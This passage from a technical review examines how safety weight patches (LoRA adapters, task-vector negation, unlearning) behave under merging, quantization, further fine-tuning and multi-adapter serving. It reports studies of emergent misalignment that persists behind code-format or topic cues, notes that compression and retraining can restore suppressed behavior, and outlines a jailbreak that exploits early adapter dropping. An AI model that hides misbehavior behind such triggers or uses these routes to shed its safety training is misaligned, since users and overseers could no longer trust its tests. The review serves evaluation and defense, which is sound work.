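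Developers can avoid much of the overlap between LoRA adapters during training. *LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) fills each adapter's A matrix with random numbers, freezes it, and trains only B. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the input directions of separately trained adapters barely overlap. One version, LoRI-D, trains all of B. The other, LoRI-S, trains only the most important 10% of B's entries, and the entries it selects for different tasks overlap by about 1%.

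The adapters can still interfere with each other. A typical input has about 9% of its length in any random 32-dimensional subspace of those 4,096 dimensions, so it activates every adapter.

### Model size and the number of merged models

In 2024, Yadav, Vu and colleagues published what was then the most systematic study of merging in large models. They used Google's PaLM-2 models with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned specialists for eight kinds of task, including summarization and question answering, and merged two, four, six or eight of them at a time. They ran 384 experiments in total, covering four merging methods, two types of base model and three random selections of specialists.

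Merging worked better in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. Performance here is the merged model's score on a task divided by the score of the specialist for that task, so 1 means no loss. For 8-billion-parameter models without instruction tuning, average performance fell from 0.66 with two specialists to 0.39 with eight. With instruction tuning, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86.

The choice of method mattered less as models grew. For the instruction-tuned 64-billion-parameter model, averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and TIES combined with DARE performed about equally well. Merging more than six of the larger instruction-tuned specialist models produced models that did better on unfamiliar tasks than a single model trained on all the specialist tasks together.

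These averages are encouraging for general abilities, but a small relative loss can be serious for safety. If a patch that makes a model refuse 95% of harmful requests kept only 86% of its effect, the model would refuse about 82%, and the share of harmful requests that get through would rise from 5% to 18%.

Newer results on smaller models are less uniform. Yang and colleagues compared merging methods on Llama-3-8B and found average improvements ranging from 0.5% with TIES to 15% with the best method. Plain averaging gave 7.4%. On Mistral-7B, TIES did better than averaging, with a 1.0% improvement compared with almost none. The 2024 finding applied to a model eight times as large, so these results don't contradict it, but developers who patch models of this size can't assume that the choice of method is unimportant.

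### Merging an aligned model with a less aligned one

Interpolating between an instruction-tuned model and its base version is a simple example of how merging dilutes safety. The instruction-tuned model equals the base plus one large task vector, which contains its safety training along with all the other changes from tuning, and mixing in base weights scales that vector down. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests this on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using mixtures with 10% to 90% base weights. The safety score on ToxiGen fell as the share of base weights grew, then leveled off near the base models' scores of roughly 43–60%.

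Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62% throughout. The paper presents this as evidence that merging doesn't release dangerous capabilities. But WMDP doesn't test whether a model will share what it knows, so a model can stop refusing harmful requests entirely and still get the same score.

The paper also argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That would follow if safety changed steadily between the two sets of weights. The ToxiGen results roughly fit this assumption for these two models, but it is not true of neural networks in general. The argument also concerns risk to the public, but a company's customers would otherwise have received the instruction-tuned model, and the merge is less safe than that.

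Merging can also add alignment to a specialist model that lacks it. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolate between the task vectors of a subject specialist and an aligned model. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe tests on Llama-3 specialists in medicine and finance. They report substantial improvements in alignment with little or no loss on tests of the specialist subjects. Because this merge combines only two vectors, each can keep a large share of its strength.

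Average scores may hide some of the damage. *AlignMerge*, a 2025 paper on merging with a dedicated safety model, describes answers from ordinary merges that stay below a toxicity classifier's threshold but drift away from the safety model on other measures. Its method allows only changes that keep the merged model close to the safety model. In the paper's examples, the merged model stays close without copying the safety model's worst behaviors, such as refusing to discuss protests or security training at all.

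### A safety adapter merged with three task adapters

Zhang, You and colleagues ran a more demanding test with four adapters for Llama-3-8B. Three covered language understanding, school math and programming. The fourth was trained on general instructions plus 2,000 safety examples. They merged all four with equal weights and measured how often the model refused harmful requests from the HEx-PHI collection.

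| Version | Refuses harmful requests | Language | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate LoRA adapters | 91.6% | 87.1 | 64.4 | 50.8 |
| LoRA, full products added | 84.4% | 85.0 | 57.8 | 22.3 |
| LoRA, A and B added separately | 79.4% | 84.8 | 54.1 | 23.3 |
| LoRA, TIES | 77.8% | 72.6 | 24.0 | 51.7 |
| LoRA, DARE | 74.1% | 79.1 | 48.9 | 53.5 |
| Separate LoRI-D adapters | 92.8% | 87.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
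| LoRI-D, full products added | 86.6% | 83.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 |
| LoRI-D, A and B added separately | 85.9% | 82.5 | 53.8 | 60.3 |

Each score in the rows for separate adapters comes from the adapter trained for that task. The code score is the share of problems with at least one correct solution in ten attempts.

Every merge weakened the safety patch. The best one, LoRI-D with full products, still refused 86.6% of harmful requests, and Zhang, You and colleagues describe it as closely matching the separate adapters. However, the share it did not refuse almost doubled, from 7.2% to 13.4%. Merging ordinary LoRA adapters using DARE raised that share from 8.4% to 25.9%. The researchers say that merging may not be enough for applications that need strong safety guarantees.

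Adding the A and B matrices of ordinary LoRA adapters separately creates unwanted products of one adapter's B with another's A, which lowered refusal by 5 points and math by 3.7 points. With LoRI-D, these products lowered refusal by only 0.7 points, as its nearly perpendicular A matrices would suggest.

The poor results for TIES here are not a fair test of the method, because Zhang, You and colleagues applied it to the A and B matrices separately. The signs in those matrices are partly arbitrary, so a sign election between two A matrices may not be meaningful. McClendon avoided this problem by merging full weight changes.

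Much of the remaining loss in LoRI probably comes from dilution. In the LoRI-S merge, every adapter had a weight of 0.3, so the safety patch was applied at less than a third of its trained strength. The refusal rate dropped from 93.8% to 84.7%, even though the adapters changed almost entirely different entries of B. Zhang, You and colleagues used equal weights because they did not want to favor any task. A model owner who cares most about safety could raise the weight of the safety adapter, but would need to check for over-refusal, which this experiment did not measure.

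### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Over-refusal makes safety patches harder to combine, because a patch that teaches refusal and one that reduces needless refusal act on the same behavior. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reported that the merging methods available at the time could not resolve this conflict. Experiments by Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest that merging can now do somewhat better.

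They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on five groups of preference data. Three groups each targeted one of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and two targeted helpfulness together with one of the others. They then merged the five resulting models into one. For comparison, they trained single models on mixtures of all the data. For the best of these models, they used a method called Hummer to select examples that conflicted less.

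In the table, the helpfulness score averages eight tests, including math, programming and general knowledge. HaluEval-Wild tests for made-up answers, Salad-Bench tests safety, and OR-Bench tests for over-refusal. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Helpfulness | HaluEval-Wild | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 |
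| Harmlessness data only | 58.82 | 53.33 | 92.36 | 27.92 |
| Best data mixture | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 |
| Plain average of five | 59.63 | 57.78 | 91.72 | 41.48 |
| Task arithmetic | 58.81 | 57.33 | 91.39 | 28.29 |
| TIES | 58.78 | 54.33 | 89.13 | 29.07 |
| Task singular vectors | 59.30 | 56.20 | 89.43 | 67.76 |
| RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 |

Yang and colleagues rank the methods by their average relative gain in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. RESM leads with 15.0%, compared with 10.2% for the best data mixture. But their harmlessness score averages Salad-Bench and OR-Bench, and RESM's gain on it comes from OR-Bench, where the merged model refuses far fewer harmless requests. On Salad-Bench, the merged model is slightly less safe than the original model.

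If Salad-Bench were the only measure of harmlessness, plain averaging's average gain would be 3.3%, higher than RESM's 2.9% and the data mixture's 2.5%. The original model refused so many harmless requests that reducing over-refusal was worthwhile, and the singular-direction methods did reduce it, but they lost one to two points on Salad-Bench. The data mixture improved both scores, so it would have been a better choice for an owner who wanted the merge to make the model refuse more harmful requests.

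The Mistral-7B results are better evidence that the patches can support each other. RESM raised the model's Salad-Bench score from 78.07 to 84.25 and its OR-Bench score from 74.68 to 80.25. Training on harmlessness data alone had raised Salad-Bench slightly more, to 85.43, but had lowered OR-Bench to 69.54. The merge kept about 84% of that patch's safety gain without the added over-refusal. Average helpfulness rose from 41.70 to 43.15, and the HaluEval-Wild score fell from 62.17 to 61.50. The best data mixture scored lower than RESM on everything except HaluEval-Wild, where it reached 62.05.

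Yang and colleagues conclude from the separate models that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. On Mistral, honesty training lowered the combined harmlessness score from 76.38 to 72.40 because OR-Bench dropped by almost 14 points, even though Salad-Bench rose from 78.07 to 83.98. Honesty training had made the model more cautious, even on harmless requests. Yang and colleagues also conclude that helpfulness training improves performance on all three goals, which was true on Llama but not on Mistral, where the HaluEval-Wild score fell from 62.17 to 60.60.

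When Yang and colleagues merged three, six, nine and twelve models, screening out unusual weight changes helped more as the number of models grew. They attribute this to errors in the preference data, which each model learns separately and which accumulate in the merge. An owner who keeps adding patches made from automatically labeled data may see errors accumulate in the same way.

These experiments and the four-adapter test used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the interpolation study used models with up to 12 billion. None of them tests whether the advantage found for large models in the 2024 study extends to safety.

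### The number of combinations to test

A merged model has one set of weights, so the owner can test it like any other model. Patches that stay separate are harder to test because operators can switch them on and off independently. Each patch has two states, so *n* patches have

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ

possible configurations. Three patches give 8 configurations and ten give 1,024, including the unpatched model. Each new patch doubles the number. If operators can also run each patch at half strength, ten patches have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, configurations.

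Arif and colleagues used 320 HarmBench requests. Running these on all 1,024 configurations would produce 327,680 answers to judge, and tests for jailbreaks, over-refusal and control tasks would add many more. Even this could still miss unsafe configurations. One that answers 1% of harmful requests has about a 4% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 320 requests (0.99³²⁰ ≈ 0.04). If all 1,024 configurations were this unsafe, the test would find no harmful answers from about 41 of them.

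Testing ten patches individually, in pairs, and all together can miss an unsafe combination of three. These tests, plus one of the unpatched model, require only 1 + 10 + 45 + 1 = 57 configurations. Pairs are a sensible place to start because, for small changes, the largest interactions involve two patches at a time. But a refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, and several small effects can add up to change it. Suppose a model refuses a request when an internal score is above zero, and the score is normally 5. If three task patches each lower it by 2, any one leaves 3 and any pair leaves 1, so the model still refuses. All three together lower it to −1, and the model complies. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) confirms that adapters that are harmless individually can be unsafe in combination, so testing patches one at a time isn't enough.

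The owner can reduce the burden by testing a short list of combinations and allowing only those. This is somewhat less flexible, but few products need all 1,024.

Developers can also train patches so that they are less likely to interact. *Palette* (2026) describes adapters that relax a model's refusals in one subject area for users with permission. With ten areas, a separate adapter for every combination would mean training 1,023. The developers instead train ten, one per area, and teach each to leave the model's activations unchanged on requests from other areas. If each adapter's output BAx is close to zero outside its own area, combining adapters should hardly change how each one works within its area. This comes close to training directly for weight disentanglement.

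Training adapters on separate areas doesn't reduce the number of configurations, but it makes most of them less likely to behave unexpectedly. The risk is greatest for requests that fall in two areas, such as a medical question about a toxic chemical. Both adapters are meant to affect the response, but training them on separate areas doesn't determine what the model should do when both apply. Tests of combined patches should therefore concentrate on these overlaps.

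## Whether a patched behavior is removed or only suppressed

When a patch lowers a model's toxicity score or attack success rate, the owner still doesn't know what happened to the behavior. There are three possibilities:

- The behavior is gone. No prompt brings it out, and the model would have to learn it again from the beginning.
- The behavior is rarer on the kinds of prompts the owner tested, but it still occurs.
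- The behavior has disappeared from the tested prompts but persists under conditions that nobody tested.

The score can't tell these apart because it is an average over one particular set of prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *u* on ordinary prompts and at rate *c* on prompts that contain some cue, such as a request formatted as computer code. If a share *s* of the test prompts contain the cue, the measured rate is

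(1 − *s*)*u* + *sc*

If no test prompt contains the cue, the test measures only how often the model misbehaves without it. A model that misbehaves on 30% of code-like prompts but on no others would then score zero, the same as a model that never misbehaves. Adding the cue to 1% of the test prompts would raise the first model's score by only 0.3 percentage points, which could be mistaken for a minor leftover error rate. The toxicity scores for GPT-2 Large have this weakness because all 1,000 test texts continued the same opening sentence.

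### Negation in unlearning benchmarks

Unlearning researchers try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain text, so their standard for removal is a model trained without that text. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to eight unlearning methods, including negation. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on text to forget and text to keep, and a second copy, the reference, only on the text to keep. They ran the experiment once with BBC news articles and once with the Harry Potter novels.

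Their main measures were:

- Verbatim memorization: how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real one, from 0 to 100.
- Knowledge memorization: how closely its answers to questions about the text match the correct answers.
- Privacy leakage: how easily an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data.
- Utility: the question-answering score on the text to keep.

Privacy leakage depends on a quantity called AUC. Here it is roughly the chance that a random passage from the text to forget surprises the model more than a random passage it has never seen. The score is

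(AUC_unlearned − AUC_reference) / AUC_reference

On the news articles, the reference model had an AUC of 0.47, close to chance. The original model had an AUC near zero because it assigned much higher probability to the text it had trained on, so its score was about (0 − 0.47)/0.47, or −100%. A large positive score also reveals the training data, because the model assigns that text suspiciously low probability.

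For negation, Lee and colleagues trained the original model for ten more epochs on the text to forget, then subtracted the full weight change.

| Measure | Original | Task vector subtracted | Never trained on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, verbatim | 58.4 | 57.2 | 20.8 |
| News, knowledge | 63.9 | 66.2 | 33.1 |
| News, privacy leakage | −99.8% | −99.8% | 0% |
| News, utility | 55.2 | 55.8 | 55.0 |
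| Books, verbatim | 99.8 | 99.7 | 14.3 |
| Books, knowledge | 59.4 | 52.4 | 28.9 |
| Books, privacy leakage | −57.5% | −57.5% | 0% |
| Books, utility | 66.9 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Negation had almost no effect, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that task vectors are "especially effective" at removing memorization. It probably had so little effect because the original model had already memorized the novels almost completely, so further training on them produced only a short task vector. A larger scaling coefficient might have helped. Another method in the comparison subtracted the same two models' output probabilities instead of their weights, and it lowered verbatim memorization to 19.7 on the news articles and 18.0 on the novels.

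Zero is the wrong target for a memorization score, because even the reference model, which never read the passages, guesses some of their words. In *MUSE*, gradient ascent without any safeguard reduced both memorization scores to zero, but it also reduced utility to zero. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found a similar problem when it traced one method's good forgetting scores to disrupted text generation. It concludes that such scores mean little without a measure of retained ability.

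Negation did better in a newer benchmark. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested whether a model that fails a direct question about a fact can still use the fact in reasoning. For example, a model may fail to name the country where Louis Joseph held citizenship (France) and yet correctly name the continent. They measured forgetting as

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

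so a drop from 80% to 32% counts as 60% forgetting. The table gives the results for negation on direct questions and three kinds of indirect ones. Chain questions link two facts, as in the example. Backward questions require the model to reject a premise because its consequence is false, and elimination questions require it to rule out the alternatives.

| Model | Direct | Chain | Backward | Elimination |
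|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 63.5% | 27.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.9% | 70.5% | 40.6% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.0% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 31.6% |

Negation therefore made the facts harder to retrieve with some types of question than with others. The Llama models kept about two fifths of their accuracy on direct questions and nearly three quarters on backward ones. The elimination scores may overstate how much the models remember, since elimination questions narrow down the possible answers and a model with no memory of the fact could sometimes guess correctly. Qian and colleagues compare each model only with its earlier version, so they can't separate guessing from remembering as they could with a reference model.

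None of the six methods Qian and colleagues tested combined strong forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning. Negation fell in the middle on all three. The benchmark covers only factual knowledge, and they warn that harmful behaviors may work differently inside a model.

### Misalignment behind contextual triggers

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *Conditional misalignment*, that a harmful behavior can persist while hidden. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

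The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers to each one, then repeated the test with prompts that resembled the bad training data. They examined three interventions:

1. Mixing the bad examples with good ones.
2. Fine-tuning the model on good examples afterward.
3. Inoculation prompting, with a system prompt that requests or excuses the bad behavior during training only.

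They also retested an older dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes, a framing that works much like inoculation prompting. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
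| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
| Inoculation prompt, answers based on Hitler's life | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

In the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The cue was unrelated to the subject of the question, but it brought back misbehavior on many subjects.

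The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When they reworded three of the questions to mention fishing, seafood or the sea, the rates of misaligned answers were 8.7%, 1.4% and 4.3%.

Inoculation prompting had the least predictable triggers. The Hitler dataset paired 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the fine-tuned model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, it almost never did so under ordinary conditions, but it did so nearly every time it was given the system prompt from training. System prompts that shared a few words with the training prompt sometimes had the same effect, including one with the opposite meaning. Results varied widely between training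 runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers. Training on the model's own outputs or including written reasoning in the data usually reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

None of these interventions was a weight patch, although some runs with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, used LoRA as the training method. Fine-tuning on good examples afterward is the closest to a patch because it repairs a model that already has the flaw. It also left by far the smallest trace, with misaligned answers at a rate of 0.41%, or about ten out of 2,400. This is weaker evidence of hidden misbehavior than the mixed-data results, though the untouched model gave no misaligned answers.

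Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it to respond to particular contexts. Good chat examples counteract the general shift but may leave the responses to code-like prompts in place. A safety adapter trained only on chat prompts could also leave them in place, because it has little effect on inputs that its A matrix maps close to zero.

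In a more realistic case, according to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and co-workers found in 2025 that safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model acted as an agent. Riché and colleagues tested inoculation adapters for similar triggers and found fewer than with inoculation prompting. Subtracted task vectors and ordinary safety adapters still need the same kind of test.

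### Later fine-tuning and compression

A suppressed behavior can also return when someone changes the weights for an unrelated reason. For example, models can stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, which shows that safety training often leaves the ability to comply intact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation based on networks whose knowledge researchers can read as logical clauses. Erasing a clause often left the weights close to their earlier values, and fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could then bring it back. When this happened, the weights mostly moved back along the path they had taken during erasure.

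*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from activations. Unlearning shifted the activations in largely the same direction across languages, and counteracting this shift recovered some of the forgotten knowledge. A control with unrelated vectors recovered much less, so the knowledge was apparently still present.

The most direct test of negation comes from robotics. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a model that controls a simulated robot arm and has ten skills, such as opening a drawer. Subtracting a skill's task vector suppressed five skills, failed to suppress three, and disabled the whole robot for the other two. The five suppressed skills each succeeded in none of 20 new trials, but the robot kept an average of only 52% of its success on the remaining skills.

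Wang and colleagues then briefly retrained the model on the drawer skill. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, while a model that had never learned the skill succeeded in none after the same amount of training. They conclude that subtraction had masked the skill. However, the comparison model seems to have been the common starting point for all the skills, so it may also have lacked the other nine. Part of the difference could then be because the retrained model was better at controlling the arm in general. The test also covers only one skill and one training run.

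Compression raises a separate problem. Operators often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, a step called quantization. With *N* bits, the usual method rounds each weight to a multiple of

step = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, explain that 4-bit compression can reverse unlearning because rounding can erase small weight changes. For example, if the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the rounding step at 4 bits is 0.1. If a patch changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is sixteen times smaller, so the change survives.

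The patch may still have some effect after rounding. A change of 0.02 is a fifth of the 0.1 rounding step, so it pushes about one weight in five across a rounding boundary, and each of those weights changes by a full 0.1. The average change over many weights is still about 0.02, but the patch becomes much noisier, so only testing can show how much of its effect survives.

Test results conflict. Qian and colleagues took the direct questions that a model had stopped answering correctly and asked them again after compression. For negation, 39–66% of the correct answers returned, depending on the model. That is a large share, but smaller than the 78–86% for gradient ascent and the 82–87% for negative preference optimization, which trains the model to disfavor the text it should forget.

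By contrast, in experiments by Abitante and colleagues, memorization scores mostly fell or barely changed after 4-bit compression. One unlearned model's verbatim score on the Harry Potter novels fell from 54.6 to 41.2, but its utility also fell from 60.1 to 50.2, so compression had damaged the model in general. Unlearning with a LoRA adapter and merging it into the model before compression kept utility almost steady, at 59.7 before compression and 58.1 after. These results support using LoRA to preserve ability, but they are little evidence that compression brought back forgotten text.

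Different ways of counting may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly after unlearning. If compression restores 24 of the 60 forgotten answers but makes 24 of the 40 correct answers wrong, the recovery rate is 40%, but the overall score stays at 40 because the gains and losses cancel. Some of the answers counted as recovered may have changed by chance.

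Newer methods reduce the problem. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised the verbatim score on the news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 and the knowledge score from 19.4 to 28.8, but both stayed below the scores of the reference model in *MUSE*. Neither score rose on the novels. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports less recovery of forgotten knowledge with a method that changes only about 0.1% of the weights. The method searches for weight values where nearby values also produce forgetting, so rounding is less likely to undo it.

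### When a lower rate is enough

A patch can be worth using even if it only suppresses a behavior. Dubiński and colleagues make this point about the interventions they criticize, which often eliminated misalignment in ordinary use and made it less common when a trigger was present. Developers can still benefit from these interventions if they don't take a clean test result as proof that the behavior was removed.

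This reply is convincing for flaws such as occasional rudeness, whose total harm depends on how often they occur. If a service gives a million answers a day and a patch lowers the share of rude ones from 1% to 0.1%, users receive 9,000 fewer rude answers each day. An insult does little harm to a user who has to construct a strange prompt to get it.

Suppression may even be preferable here. A model that had truly lost all knowledge of insults would be useless for moderating a forum.

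The reply fails for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, because a single success can be enough. If each attempt works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Even if a patch lowers the chance that a single attempt elicits the behavior from 10% to 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk is greater if outsiders can download the weights, because they can then modify the model as well as prompt it. If the model runs only on the owner's computers, limiting repeated attempts and adding separate filters can make suppression more useful, though these measures do not remove the knowledge.

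Many flaws fall between these two cases, and how much they matter depends mainly on how often the hidden condition occurs in real use. Misbehavior that appears only when the model formats an answer as code might almost never affect a recipe service, but ordinary work with a programming assistant would trigger it.

### Tests that would support a claim of removal

A developer who claims that a patch removed a behavior needs to compare the patched model with one that never had it. The two models should behave alike on direct questions, indirect questions, other languages and longer agentic tasks. The prompts should also include cues from the data that taught the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know the data is unlikely to guess these cues, so the original model's developer is in a much better position to run this test than a customer.

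The relearning test by Wang and colleagues provides stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. If the behavior is gone, the patched model should need about as much training to learn it as the comparison model. The comparison model should have all the other abilities of the patched one, because otherwise faster relearning could come from general skill rather than leftover knowledge. The developer should also repeat the behavioral tests after harmless fine-tuning and after compression. Applying the same changes to the comparison model shows how much of any apparent return of the behavior is due to chance.

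Each test needs control tasks and enough trials. If a test has no successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 16%, by the calculation that Wang and colleagues use.

If a flaw came from recent fine-tuning, the developer can create a comparison model by repeating that fine-tuning without the bad examples. Creating one for toxicity is much harder, because a language model learns toxicity from text throughout its original training data. The developer would have to filter all of that data and retrain from scratch, the expense that patches are meant to avoid. Without a comparison model, the developer can show that toxic answers have become rare under many conditions, but has little basis for claiming that the patched model can no longer produce them.

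## Applying, removing and moving a patch in practice

An operator can install a patch in three ways, which differ in how many resources the patch takes to run and whether the operator can undo it exactly.

| Form | Added cost | How to withdraw it | Does that restore the exact earlier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter attached at run time | Extra computation at every step, plus a small file per patch | Stop computing BAx | Yes |
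| Adapter folded into the weights | No extra computation, but a full copy of the model per version | Subtract BA or reload the saved base weights | Only reloading guarantees it |
| Merged model | No extra computation, but a full copy of the model per version | Reload the saved weights or repeat the merge without the patch | Only reloading guarantees it |

Attached adapters take far less storage than folded-in or merged models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the operator stores one base model and one small file for each adapter. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) gives the size of a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B as 35 megabytes. The model takes up about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A hundred patched versions would need about 6.9 gigabytes with attached adapters, but 340 gigabytes as folded-in or merged models.

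Folding the patch into the model's weights makes more sense when every user needs the same patch. The operator then stores only one patched model and avoids the overhead that Arif and colleagues measured.

### When subtraction restores the earlier model

Detaching an adapter leaves the base weights unchanged. If the adapter has been merged into the base weights, subtracting it restores them exactly in theory but not in practice, because computers round each result to a number they can store.

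Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. The next number above 1.0 in this format is 1.0078125, and the next one below is 0.99609375. Suppose a patch adds 0.003 to a weight of 1.0, and the operator later subtracts it:

1. 1.0 + 0.003 = 1.003, which rounds back to 1.0.
2. 1.0 − 0.003 = 0.997, which rounds to 0.99609375.

Applying the patch did not change this weight, but removing the patch lowered it by 0.0039, an error larger than the change the patch was meant to make.

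The error arises because the gap between neighboring representable numbers halves below 1.0. Where the gaps are equal, adding and then subtracting the same amount moves a weight up and back down by the same number of gaps, so it normally returns to its starting value. The gap changes at every power of two (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on), and only weights near a power of two are at risk. Most weights will therefore be restored exactly, but in a model with billions of them, some probably will not.

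Rounding can also weaken a folded-in patch while it is in use. For weights near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00005 disappears. An attached adapter keeps such small changes because B and A stay separate from the model's weights. An operator who tested an adapter while it was attached should test it again after folding it in.

Exact reversal requires the saved base weights. For a model with seven billion weights, that is a 14-gigabyte file, which is little storage for a reliable way to undo the patch.

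Some merges can't be reversed by subtraction, even without rounding. In the earlier TIES example, patch A was (0.8, −0.05, 0.3), patch B was (−0.5, 0.6, 0.1), and the merged change was (0.8, 0.6, 0.3). Subtracting patch B from the merged change gives (1.3, 0, 0.2) instead of patch A, because TIES had discarded B's −0.5 and the merged change never contained it. To withdraw B, the owner has to start again from the base model and add A alone.

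DARE causes the same problem. In the earlier example, it turned each change of 0.07 into either 0 or 0.10, so subtracting the original 0.07 leaves an error of either −0.07 or 0.03. The owner could reverse the merge by saving the exact change to each weight and subtracting that instead, but the saved changes would be as large as the model.

A patch is harder to remove cleanly if the model has been trained further since it was applied. In the earlier example, a tiny network multiplies its input x by *a* and then by *b*, with both weights starting at 1. A patch raises *a* to 2, so the output is 2x. Later training aims for an output of 3x and gets there by raising *b* to 1.5. If the owner now subtracts the patch, *a* returns to 1 and the output becomes 1.5x, which is neither the original x nor the 3x reached by later training, because the change to *b* was fitted to the patched value of *a*.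 An owner who may want to withdraw a patch should save a copy of the model before any further training, and be prepared to repeat that training after the patch is removed.

### Serving many patches from one base model

An operator with many customers may want to give each one a different patch. Serving programs such as vLLM and S-LoRA do this with one shared copy of the base model and a collection of adapters.

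These programs process many requests together in a batch. At each step, the model produces the next word or word fragment of every answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, describe how vLLM handles different adapters within one batch. For each adapted layer, the server does the following:

1. Multiply the inputs of all requests by the shared matrix W.
2. Group the requests by adapter, and multiply each group's inputs by its own A and then its own B.
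3. Add each result to the output for the same request.

The model computes only Wx for a request without an adapter. The operator switches a customer to another patch by assigning a different adapter to the customer's next request, leaving the base model in place.

The cost depends heavily on how many different adapters appear in a batch. Li, Wang and colleagues measured the time per step for a fixed batch of 256 requests:

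| Model | 8 adapters | 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.91 ms | 48.82 ms |
| Mistral-7B | 35.72 ms | 80.04 ms |

Each step took more than twice as long with 128 adapters, even though the number of requests was the same. Much of the extra time was wasted because vLLM reserves work on the graphics processor (GPU) for each adapter as if that adapter served the whole batch. If the processor handles requests in blocks of 16, an adapter with ten requests needs one block but gets sixteen. Reserving only enough blocks for the adapter with the most requests reduced the time spent on 128 adapters by about 28% on both models.

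Switching between a few adapters can add little overhead. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the overhead was minimal with three adapters for Qwen3-8B in vLLM. With 32 adapters of rank 64, the newer software in *EpiLoRA* (2026) processed 5–9% more text per second than vLLM's best setup on seven of nine combinations of model and hardware. The gain is useful, but its size suggests that vLLM is already fairly efficient at this scale.

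LoRazor saves more time by dropping an adapter partway through an answer and letting the base model finish. On a medical exam, Llama-3.2-3B could skip 92% of its adapter steps and lose only 0.63 percentage points of accuracy, although dropping the adapter early reduced accuracy more in math and science. Early dropping and the smaller reservations together raised the number of requests served per second by up to 3.02 times and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.82 points.

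A safety patch is a poor candidate for this shortcut. The tests covered math, database queries, medicine and science, but not refusals. If the patched model has begun to refuse, the base model may well complete the refusal. But a jailbreak could ask for a harmless introduction first, so that the server drops the patch before the harmful part of the answer begins.

Removing an adapter in the middle of a conversation does not fully remove its influence. To avoid repeating work, a server stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for all the text so far. The model uses these results when it writes the next word, and the ones computed before the removal still reflect the adapter. To get the base model's exact behavior, the server has to process the conversation again from the start.

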